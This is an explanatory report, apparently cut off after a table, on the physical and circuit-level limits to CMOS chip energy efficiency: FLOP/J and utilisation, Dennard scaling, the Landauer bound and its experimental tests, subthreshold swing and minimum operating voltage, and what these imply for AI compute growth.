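# Physical limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS chips and what they imply for AI compute growth

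## How a CMOS chip uses energy and how efficiency is measured

Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators that train and run AI models. A CMOS chip uses electrical energy to do arithmetic and releases practically all of that energy as heat. The amount of arithmetic computers do per unit of energy has grown since the vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s, but it cannot grow forever. This matters for AI because new electricity supply takes years to build, so a data centre with a fixed grid connection can compute faster only by getting more computation from the energy it already receives.

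One identity ties the quantities together:

operations performed = power × time × FLOP/J × utilisation

Power is energy per second. One watt is one joule (J) per second, so multiplying power by time gives energy. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/J is the number of operations a chip can do per joule at full speed, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt. Utilisation is the share of full speed that a real workload achieves.

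NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, rates its H100 GPU at 700 W and about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Dividing the operations per second by the power gives an efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Over a day, the chip uses about 60 million joules at its rated power and performs roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations at 40% utilisation. If the power stays at 700 W, only a higher FLOP/J or a higher utilisation can raise the number of operations per day.

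### Utilisation

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and in large training runs it is well below that. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, and an average of 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found an average of about 20% across a set of NVIDIA's own large clusters, below the 35–50% that engineers consider healthy. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would give a one-time 2.5-fold increase in output.

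Much of the shortfall comes from arithmetic units sitting idle until data arrives. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a GPU in this state can look busy while its utilisation drops. Better software recovers some of the loss. In six months, NVIDIA made training of one large model, DeepSeek-V3, 1.5 times as fast on unchanged hardware. Reported utilisation can be wrong, though. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 288-GPU job for which the software reported 54% utilisation but counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's operations.

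### Precision and boundary

A FLOP/J figure is hard to interpret without its precision, the number of bits used to store each number. For one GPU of its Rubin generation, NVIDIA lists 33 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits (FP64), 4,000 trillion at 16 bits (FP16), 17,500 trillion at 8 bits (FP8) and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits (FP4). The same chip therefore performs about a thousand times as many operations per second at FP4 as at FP64. Part of the reason is that longer numbers need bigger circuits. In a simple design, the circuitry of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also uses this approximation.

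Utilisation also depends on precision. A Rubin GPU that delivers 1,000 trillion FLOP/s runs at 25% of its FP16 peak, or 3% of its FP4 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the throughput of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, which is a fair way to compare speeds but does not show how much of the 4-bit units' capacity is used. Multiplying FLOP/J by utilisation is valid only if both figures are for the same precision.

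Peak figures on datasheets can also mislead, because many assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero but the skipped operations are still counted. The H100's headline FP16 figure is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and NVIDIA notes in small print that it halves without sparsity. The figures used here are dense, meaning they don't assume sparsity.

Then there is the boundary, meaning the equipment whose power goes into the sum. Rubin serves again as the example. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the power rating of one GPU at 2.3 kW. NVIDIA uses 227 kW for a rack of 72, which also holds processors and network switches. In a representative 100 MW site, according to NVIDIA, 20 MW goes to cooling and other overhead before it reaches a rack. Simple division gives these results:

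| What the power covers | FP16 FLOP/J | FP4 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 2.3 kW | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| One rack, 227 kW | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 100 MW site, 80 MW of racks at full rating | 1.0 × 10¹² | 0.9 × 10¹³ |
| 100 MW site as NVIDIA specifies it, 40,000 GPUs | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The last row makes a whole site look more efficient than a single rack because it divides peak arithmetic throughput by less than peak power. The site's 40,000 GPUs fill about 556 racks, which at 227 kW each would draw 126 MW, more than the site receives. NVIDIA's design relies on real workloads seldom drawing the full rating everywhere at once. This kind of rating, called the thermal design power, is used to plan cooling and wiring, and actual draw can be lower.

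Measured energy depends just as much on what is counted. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) put the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant at 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the accelerators in the most efficient data centres. Counting all equipment and building overhead across the whole fleet gave 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for accelerators, 0.06 for host processors and their memory, and 0.02 each for idle machines and building overhead.

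FLOP/s per watt can refer to peak speed or to speed sustained on a real task. The Green500 ranking of supercomputers, for instance, uses sustained speed (*Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, 2025). A sustained figure already includes utilisation, so also multiplying by utilisation, the last factor in the identity, would count the same loss twice.

### The gate and the CV² rule

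A logic gate is the smallest circuit that computes anything. A CMOS gate pairs two types of transistor that act as opposite switches. In the simplest gate, an inverter, a pMOS transistor connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is low, and an nMOS transistor connects the output to ground when the input is high. In either state one of the two switches is open, so no steady current can run from supply to ground. When the output changes, current flows and charges or discharges a small capacitor made up of the output wire and the inputs of the next gates.

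Older circuit types drew power all the time. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a gate is switching only around 1% of the time even in a very active machine, and the move to CMOS in the 1980s cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold.

Charging and discharging a capacitor of capacitance C once uses CV² of energy, where V is the supply voltage. Charging it to V takes a charge of CV, and the supply delivers all of that charge at voltage V, so it provides CV² of energy. The capacitor stores only half of this, because its own voltage rises from zero to V and averages V/2 as the charge arrives. The other ½CV² becomes heat in the pMOS transistor. When the input flips back, the nMOS transistor connects the capacitor to ground, and the stored ½CV² becomes heat too.

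With a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and today's supply of about 0.7 V, each cycle of charging and discharging uses CV² = 0.49 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. This energy does not depend on the transistor's resistance, so a transistor with lower resistance charges the capacitor faster but wastes the same amount. The loss comes from connecting the capacitor abruptly to a fixed voltage, which reversible (adiabatic) circuits try to avoid by raising the voltage gradually. Some authors quote ½CV² for each charge or discharge and others quote CV² for the full cycle, a common source of factor-of-two errors.

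Multiplying the energy per cycle by the number of cycles per second gives the switching power of a whole chip, which is activity factor × C × V² × clock frequency. Here C is the chip's total capacitance, and the activity factor is the fraction of it that is charged and discharged in each clock cycle. Because voltage is squared, halving it cuts switching power by three quarters, while halving any other factor cuts it by half.

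Switching is not the only drain. Ho and colleagues give rough present costs for the main sources, in femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ J):

- Transistor switching: 0.1 to 100 fJ for one gate.
- Interconnect, the wires within and between chips: about 600 fJ to send a bit across a chip, and 1,000 to 10,000 fJ to send it to another chip.
- Leakage through transistors that are meant to be off: about 0.001 fJ per transistor in the time of one switch.
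- Short-circuit current, which flows for the instant when both switches of a gate partly conduct: about 20 fJ in an inverter.
- Memory: about 10 fJ to store a bit in DRAM, the separate chips that hold most of a computer's working data, and about 5,000 fJ to fetch it.

These figures are energies per event, and some events happen far more often than others. The leakage figure is small, but leakage never stops. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak 520 W at the rate they cite for a single device. They also cite a 2014 finding that leakage was under 2% of processor energy, so most transistors in a product must leak much less than the single-device figure. Wires use more energy than leakage does. They accounted for about half of switching power in a 2004 measurement, and Ho and colleagues think wires probably dominate now, because transistors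 have shrunk while the capacitance of a millimetre of wire has hardly changed.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, the industry had a method for improving nearly everything at once, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Each generation, every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of κ, usually 1.4, and the voltage falls by the same factor. Capacitance then falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the energy per switch falls by κ³, which *The Future of Microprocessors* puts at a 65% saving. The smaller gate also switches κ times faster, so its power falls by κ². Its area falls by κ² too, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same heat.

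The recipe stopped working because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and designers had to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the gates from becoming slow. But the threshold is in effect an energy barrier that holds electrons back, and at any temperature above absolute zero some electrons have enough energy to cross it. Near room temperature, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, according to the National Research Council. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so for many years leakage was too small to matter. By the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, it had become a noticeable part of chip power, and both voltages nearly stopped falling.

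Current also leaked through the insulating layer inside the transistor, which had become too thin to block it, at under seven atoms, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Manufacturers changed the insulating material in 2007 and kept shrinking transistors, but voltage no longer fell as it had before.

When voltage stops falling, each new generation of chips cuts the energy of a switch by a factor of κ instead of κ³. If the same area holds κ² times as many gates running κ times faster, power per square millimetre doubles. Chips could not accommodate that increase. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that air cooling reached its limit at about 130 W per processor, and that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. Rambus, a chip company, describes a general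 industry consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007.

From then on, power limited chip speed. A chip's power is its energy per operation times its operations per second, so under a fixed power limit, speed can rise only as fast as energy per operation falls. Earlier designs had gained speed by using more energy per instruction. The National Research Council reports that, on equal manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the older i486 but drew 23 times the power, and so used about four times the energy per instruction. After 2005 the industry turned to many simpler processors working in parallel, an approach GPUs have taken furthest. Liquid cooling has since raised the power limit for a single chip far above 130 W, and AI data centres are more often limited by the power available to the whole site.

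### Three meanings of "limit"

People who debate how much more efficient chips can become often confuse limits set by the laws of physics with limits of CMOS and limits on what is practical to build.

Some limits on energy efficiency come from physical laws that apply to any machine that meets their conditions, whatever it is made of. The best-known is the Landauer bound, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. Other limits are specific to CMOS because they come from applying such laws to one kind of switch. One example is the tenfold rise in leakage per 100 millivolts, which results from heat and the way the transistor blocks current, so better manufacturing cannot remove it. A switch that worked on another principle might avoid this limit, although the National Research Council warned that many proposed successors also hold electrons behind a barrier and would face power limits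 of their own.

Practical limits depend on cost, cooling, manufacturing defects and the speed that customers will accept, and they change over time. It once seemed impossible to make 65-nanometre features with 193-nanometre light, but manufacturers pushed the same light to 14 nanometres by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. Industry roadmaps once expected 10 GHz processors at the 45-nanometre generation, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Markov, who gives both examples, concludes that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology, while limits from first principles are too distant to constrain anyone much.

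The different kinds of limit are hard to separate in practice. For example, leakage limits how much energy any CMOS chip can save by lowering its supply voltage. But designers also keep the supply voltage above the threshold voltage by some margin for speed and reliability, and a chip that doesn't need to run fast can use a smaller margin.

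## Thermodynamic theory: the least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, usually 0, regardless of its previous value. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. The product kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion in one particle, and physicists use it as a unit for energies this small.

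### Deriving the bound

The argument uses entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W.

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset only one state is possible. Its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero, so the memory has lost k ln 2.
3. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
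4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ J and the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The same reasoning covers logic gates. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a step taking n equally likely states to m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, turns four possible input pairs into two outputs. If the circuit doesn't keep the inputs, the gate must release at least kT ln(4/2), the same minimum as for erasing one bit.

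Cooling a chip lowers the bound in proportion to T, but this saves no energy overall. At 4 K the bound is 75 times lower than at 300 K, yet even a perfect refrigerator releases 75 joules into a 300 K room for every joule it takes from a 4 K chip. The minimum total energy per erased bit is therefore still kT ln 2 with T = 300 K.

### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the principle for fifty years, because the heat from one erasure is far too small for a thermometer to measure. Physicists later learned to calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces acting on it.

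In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues made a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second gave the bead two places to rest, called wells, with an energy barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

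To reset the memory to 1, the team dimmed the laser over one second until the barrier was only 2.2 kT high. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead to the right with steadily increasing force, before stopping the push and raising the barrier again. The bead usually ended in the right well wherever it had started. Averaged over more than 600 cycles, the heat fell as the team erased more slowly, and it levelled off near kT ln 2. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a fuller account, gives a fitted limit of 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical 0.693 kT.

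That agreement depends on some corrections. At most about 95% of the erasures succeeded, and a 95% success rate reduces the bound to 0.49 kT. The team therefore approximated complete erasure by averaging over only the successful runs. They also measured only the heat from the push. Simulations suggested that the steps they left out contributed heat equal to about 10% of the bound.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed most of these problems. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the electric force that the particle would have felt at that point in a double well. This let the team use a 13 kT barrier, high enough to prevent accidental crossings. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. In a control, the team lowered and raised the barrier in the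 same way but did not push the particle to one side, so two final states remained possible. This took only 0.05 kT. The control is the more informative result because it links the heat to the loss of a possible state rather than to the handling of the particle.

*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports that slow erasure of a later memory, made from a tiny vibrating beam in air, reached the bound with 1% uncertainty. It also lists tests on electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems, so the evidence no longer comes only from particles in water. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical experiment similar to the control experiment. Charge crossed a resistor without losing information and released much less energy than kT ln 2.

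Some experiments find erasures that use less than kT ln 2. *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) predicted that individual erasures could do so, because thermal motion sometimes pushes the particle the right way without outside work. This happened in both bead experiments, but the averages stayed above the bound. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that even the average can be lower when the two wells have different shapes. This is consistent with the second law, because a particle has more entropy within a wider well, so moving it there offsets part of the entropy lost by erasing the bit.

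All these figures exclude the energy used by the laser, camera and computer, which is far greater than kT. The experiments confirm the least heat the memory itself must release, but they don't show how to build an efficient computer.

### Objections to the principle

A minority of physicists and philosophers, including John Earman and John Norton, reject Landauer's principle or accept only part of it. One objection to step 1 of the derivation is that a stored bit is always either 0 or 1, so the probability of one half describes an observer's ignorance, and it is not obvious why ignorance should produce heat. *Entropy Cost of "Erasure" in Physically Irreversible Processes* (2023) accepts this objection and limits the principle to physical processes that are irreversible in themselves.

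In the 2012 experiment, Bérut and colleagues knew where the bead was at the start of every cycle but still measured about kT ln 2 of heat, because their procedure did not use that knowledge. The same procedure had to bring the bead to the same final state from either starting state. A procedure that used the knowledge could in principle reset the bit with less energy, but it would need a record of the bit's value, and someone would eventually have to erase that record.

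Critics also call the argument circular. Physicists have used Landauer's principle to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to produce useful work without expending any. They usually answer that the demon must erase its record of the molecules, which takes at least as much work as the demon gained. But the derivation above assumes the second law, so it cannot independently prove that law. This hardly matters for chips, where the question is what the second law implies, and few people expect a processor to break it.

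A more practical objection is that energy released as heat is not always lost. Condon and colleagues describe a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit and releases kT ln 2 of heat. Letting the piston slowly back up recovers the work, but makes the bit random again. Erasure can therefore be thermodynamically reversible even though it is logically irreversible, meaning that nobody can tell what the old value was. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) concludes that Landauer's minimum is not the same as a machine's long-term energy use, because the energy used to erase a memory can in principle be recovered when the memory fills with random data. Ordinary chips have no mechanism for recovering this energy, so they lose it with each erasure.

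Finally, the bound applies only if all the energy used is counted. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine supplied with blank memory can store information with arbitrarily little heat, because the energy needed to blank the memory was spent elsewhere. Data centres continually reuse the same memory, so they cannot benefit from this exception.

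### From erasures to operations

Comparing the bound with a chip's FLOP/J requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases, and two ways of counting them give very different results.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, counts only an operation's input and output bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

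This method's weakness is that its answer depends on what one treats as a single operation. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ FLOP, but the inputs contain only 2n² numbers and the result n². At 8 bits per number, the calculation loses 8n² bits, or 4/n bits per FLOP. For n = 1,000, that is 0.004 bits per FLOP instead of 10. A machine could reach that figure only by avoiding erasure in all the steps between input and output, which is the aim of reversible computing. The ten-erasure figure thus describes an odd hybrid that erases almost nothing during each operation but discards the inputs when the operation ends.

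The alternative is to count gates. A textbook multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers uses 64 AND gates to multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other. It adds the results with 48 full adders of five gates each and 8 half adders of two gates each, for a total of 320 gates. With random inputs, an XOR gate loses one bit and an AND gate loses about 1.2, so one erasure per gate is a fair approximation. The ceiling is then about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ multiplications per joule, about thirty times lower than the ceiling from counting inputs and outputs. Real floating-point circuits differ in detail, and longer numbers need many more gates, about 1,400 for the same design at 16 bits.

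Gate counts are also inexact, because they can overstate the least heat a circuit must release. Condon and colleagues analysed circuits that check whether a set of random bits are all 1. If AND gates combine the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, the heat wasted beyond the Landauer limit grows in proportion to the number of bits. If the gates instead add one bit at a time to a running result, the waste stays below a fixed amount, but the calculation takes much longer. In one standard sorting circuit, the waste grows more slowly than the number of gates.

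Counting inputs and outputs works for questions about machines of any design, including designs nobody knows how to build. Counting gates is better for an ordinary digital circuit, because each gate overwrites its own output. Both counts assume that a gate can operate at kT ln 2, which conventional logic cannot do reliably.

### Why reliable logic needs more

A switch or memory cell keeps its state because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1. Thermal motion occasionally pushes the state over the barrier, with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per attempt, where E is the height of the barrier. If E were kT ln 2, the probability would be one half, and the stored bit would be random.

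Suppose a chip has 10¹¹ transistors, an activity factor of 10% and a clock frequency of 1 GHz, and its designers accept one thermal error a year.

- The number of switchings per second is 10¹¹ × 0.1 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁹.
- A year has 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chip makes 3.2 × 10²⁶ switchings a year.
- One error in that number requires e^(−E/kT) = 1/(3.2 × 10²⁶), so E = kT ln(3.2 × 10²⁶), or about 61 kT.
- At 300 K this is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, 88 times the Landauer bound.

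The required energy barrier changes little with the assumptions, because it depends on them only logarithmically. Accepting one error a second lowers the required barrier to 44 kT. If every transistor, switching or not, had 10¹² chances a second to fail, the barrier would need to be 70 kT.

Whether a chip must turn the whole 61 kT into heat depends on how it switches, and writers often disagree because they have different machines in mind. The forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* criticises an estimate by Jacob Cannell, which assumed that every erasure loses the full energy of a reliable bit. The post argues that physics requires a loss of only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit. Cannell replied that any conventional computer does lose the full amount. Both are right about the machines they describe. Jun and colleagues erased a bit behind a 13 kT barrier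 using 0.71 kT, because they raised and lowered the barrier slowly. A CMOS gate charges its capacitor abruptly and so loses all the energy it uses. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, conclude that thermal noise sets the practical limit for conventional CMOS, while circuits that recover the switching energy could go lower.

The table shows how much this matters for the 8-bit multiplier. The last row assumes that every gate switches once per multiplication and turns 61 kT into heat.

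| Assumption | Energy per operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 320 gates at kT ln 2 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 320 gates at 61 kT | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The highest figure is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, so a claim about "the Landauer limit" of AI hardware means little unless the reader knows which assumption it uses. Ho and colleagues model CMOS specifically and get a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, even though they assume 4-bit numbers.

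### The cost of speed

The bound also assumes that the machine has unlimited time. *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020) points out that this is never true of a practical system. For many simple memories, the least work needed to erase a bit in a time τ is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a time that depends on the device. It is comparable to the time a particle takes to drift from one state to the other. Halving the time allowed therefore doubles the extra cost. B was about 8 seconds in the 2012 experiment and about 20 seconds for Jun and colleagues, whose wells were farther apart. For the vibrating beam it was about 4 milliseconds.

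The work needed also depends on the erasure procedure. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) finds that for very fast erasure, the best procedure can take as little as a quarter of the work if the particle doesn't have to reach equilibrium by the end. Barros and colleagues used machine learning to find good procedures for their beam. When they erased faster than the beam could exchange heat with the air, the work grew more slowly than the formula predicts. In the ideal case with no heat exchange, squeezing two states into one takes an average of kT instead of kT ln 2.

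A chip running at 1 GHz has one nanosecond per cycle. Its memory elements would need a B of less than about 0.7 nanoseconds to keep the extra energy below the Landauer bound. Known physics does not seem to rule this out. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of one particle, such as an electron. Their result suggests that the shortest time for erasure is ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K that is about 25 femtoseconds, about 40,000 times shorter than a nanosecond.

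*Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) reports measurements on working memory cells in which heat rose in proportion to the duration of the operation, rather than falling as the simple formula predicts. This is probably because the cells constantly leak current, so slowing the operation to approach the Landauer bound would waste more energy.

### From the bound to real chips

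The chip in the reliability example, which performs 10¹⁹ switchings a second, would use 0.03 W at the Landauer bound and 2.5 W at 61 kT per switching. NVIDIA's H100, which has a similar number of transistors, is rated at 700 W. Thermodynamics alone does not determine how much of that difference engineers could remove. For example, Markov reports that chips of the early 2010s lost 30–60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, but moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for any machine, whatever its material, that erases information and does not recover the energy. How close silicon can come to that minimum depends on the voltages and capacitances of its transistors and wires.

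## Circuit theory: the least energy needed to switch a transistor and charge a wire

A CMOS gate loses CV² of energy each time its output charges and discharges. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates a capacitance of about 64 attofarads (10⁻¹⁸ farads) for a single state-of-the-art transistor. At 0.7 V, a full cycle therefore loses about 31 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ J), or 7,600 kT. Reliable switching needs far less, 61 kT for a chip that makes one thermal error a year and about 100 kT by the estimate that Mamaluy and colleagues use.

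Today's transistors use so much energy mostly because of their supply voltage, not because of thermal noise. Running the same transistor at a tenth of the voltage would save 99% of the energy. Manufacturers still reduce the capacitance with each generation, but the voltage has almost stopped falling because transistors turn off too gradually.

### Threshold voltage and subthreshold swing

A transistor passes current from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. An energy barrier in the channel holds electrons back, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, lowers that barrier. Engineers also call a small logic circuit a gate.

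The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct well. Cao, Bu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The future transistors* that below this voltage, the channel holds very few mobile electrons, so extra gate voltage lowers the barrier directly and the current grows exponentially. Above it, the channel is full of electrons that shield the barrier from the gate, so the current grows only about linearly.

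The subthreshold swing measures how sharply a transistor turns off. It is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold (by one decade) below the threshold, in millivolts per decade. A smaller swing is better. For ordinary transistors it has a minimum, which follows from the energies of the electrons:

1. Electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies. The share with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT).
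2. Raising the gate voltage by ΔV lowers the barrier by at most qΔV, where q is the charge of one electron. The current then grows by a factor of e^(qΔV/kT).
3. For a tenfold increase, qΔV/kT must equal ln 10, so ΔV = (kT/q) ln 10.
4. At 300 K, kT/q (the thermal voltage) is 25.9 mV and ln 10 is 2.303. The result is 59.5 mV, which engineers round to 60 mV per decade.

This derivation does not depend on silicon. Cao and colleagues cite a carbon-nanotube transistor with a swing of 73 mV per decade and one with a single-layer molybdenum disulfide channel at 74 mV per decade, both close to the limit but not below it.

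Most transistors have a swing above 60 mV per decade because the source, the drain and the silicon underneath also influence the channel, so only part of the gate voltage reaches the barrier (hence "at most" in step 2). *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) uses 90 mV per decade as a typical value for the 180-nanometre generation, which means that about two thirds of the gate voltage was effective. Heat also raises the ideal swing, to 74 mV per decade at 100 °C. Better transistors can therefore improve on the National Research Council's rule of thumb of 100 mV per decade, but only down to the thermal limit.

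This is why voltage scaling ended. Alon, Liu and Kuhn (2015), in *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors*, point out that kT/q does not shrink with the transistor, a problem Dennard foresaw. At 90 mV per decade, halving a 300 mV threshold makes a transistor leak 46 times as much when off, so designers could no longer lower the threshold along with the supply voltage.

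A switch that doesn't send electrons over a barrier can escape the limit. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through the barrier by a quantum effect, so the current doesn't depend on how many of them are hot. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025) notes that such devices can have swings below 60 mV. Communications of the ACM's *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play* describes a nanowire version that could run at 0.3 V, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 V for the most advanced silicon. Negative-capacitance transistors are meant to get the same result by amplifying the gate voltage. *Transmission Engineering as a route to Subthermal Switching* (2015) cautions that a transistor with a small swing must also carry enough current when it is on, because otherwise it saves power only by switching more slowly.

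### The lowest voltage at which logic works

Each logic gate in a chain has to pass on the difference between 0 and 1 at least as clearly as it received it, or the signal fades after a few gates. In an inverter, a small change at the input must therefore produce at least an equal change at the output. The ratio of output change to input change is called the gain, and the lowest possible supply voltage is the one at which the gain is 1.

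When both transistors of an inverter are below their thresholds, setting their currents equal gives the gain at the midpoint:

gain = (e^(V/2V_T) − 1)/n

V_T is the thermal voltage, kT/q. The letter n stands for the swing S divided by its ideal value, V_T ln 10. Setting the gain to 1 gives

V_min = 2 V_T ln(1 + S/(V_T ln 10))

With an ideal swing this is 2 × 25.9 mV × ln 2, or 36 mV. Zhai and colleagues give the same formula with the numbers filled in, credit it to Richard Swanson and James Meindl, and get 48 mV for a swing of 90 mV per decade.

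Ho and colleagues also quote 36 mV, but their printed formula omits the logarithm and so gives 104 mV. The error doesn't affect their estimate of the limits of CMOS, because they consider 36 mV unrealistic and assume that practical chips need at least 100 mV.

The 36 mV figure describes an ideal inverter that can only just distinguish 0 from 1. The abstract of Swanson and Meindl (1972), *Ion-implanted complementary MOS transistors in low-voltage circuits*, puts the smallest working supply higher, at about 8kT/q, which is 207 mV at 300 K. Meindl and Davis (2000), in *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, analysed the ideal case and found a minimum switching energy of kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer bound. This agrees with the 36 mV figure, since a capacitor that holds a single electron at that voltage stores ½qV, which is kT ln 2.

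Circuits can get close to the ideal. In simulations by Zhai and colleagues, a chain of inverters still worked at 48 mV, although the signal inside it varied by less than 30 mV. *Sub-Threshold Design* mentions a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that switches continuously, that ran at 80 mV with an extra voltage applied to its transistors' bodies to adjust them. But a processor needs far more than a loop of inverters. Ho and colleagues calculate that at 36 mV a transistor carries at most four times as much current when on as when off. They expect that correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

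### The minimum-energy point

A chip can also waste energy by running at too low a voltage. Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 inverters and added up the energy used as one signal change travelled from end to end. The switching energy fell with the square of the voltage. Below the transistors' threshold voltage, however, the current that charges each inverter's output falls exponentially as the supply voltage falls, so the signal took much longer to arrive. All 50 inverters leaked while it travelled. Total energy was lowest at 200 mV. At 180 mV, leakage used more energy than switching.

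*Atomic threshold-switching enabled MoS2 transistors towards ultralow-power electronics* expresses this trade-off in one formula:

E ≈ CV² (α + γ × 10^(−V/S))

The activity factor α accounts for switching. The other term accounts for leakage, and its constant γ depends on the circuit. In the model of Zhai and colleagues, γ is 2.1 times the number of inverters in the chain, or 105 for a chain of 50. With this γ, α = 1 and S = 90 mV, the formula reproduces their result. The table gives switching energy and travel time relative to their values at 200 mV.

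| Supply voltage | Switching energy | Leakage energy | Total energy | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mV | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.36 | 0.12 |
| 250 mV | 1.56 | 0.27 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| 200 mV | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1.0 |
| 180 mV | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.66 | 1.5 |
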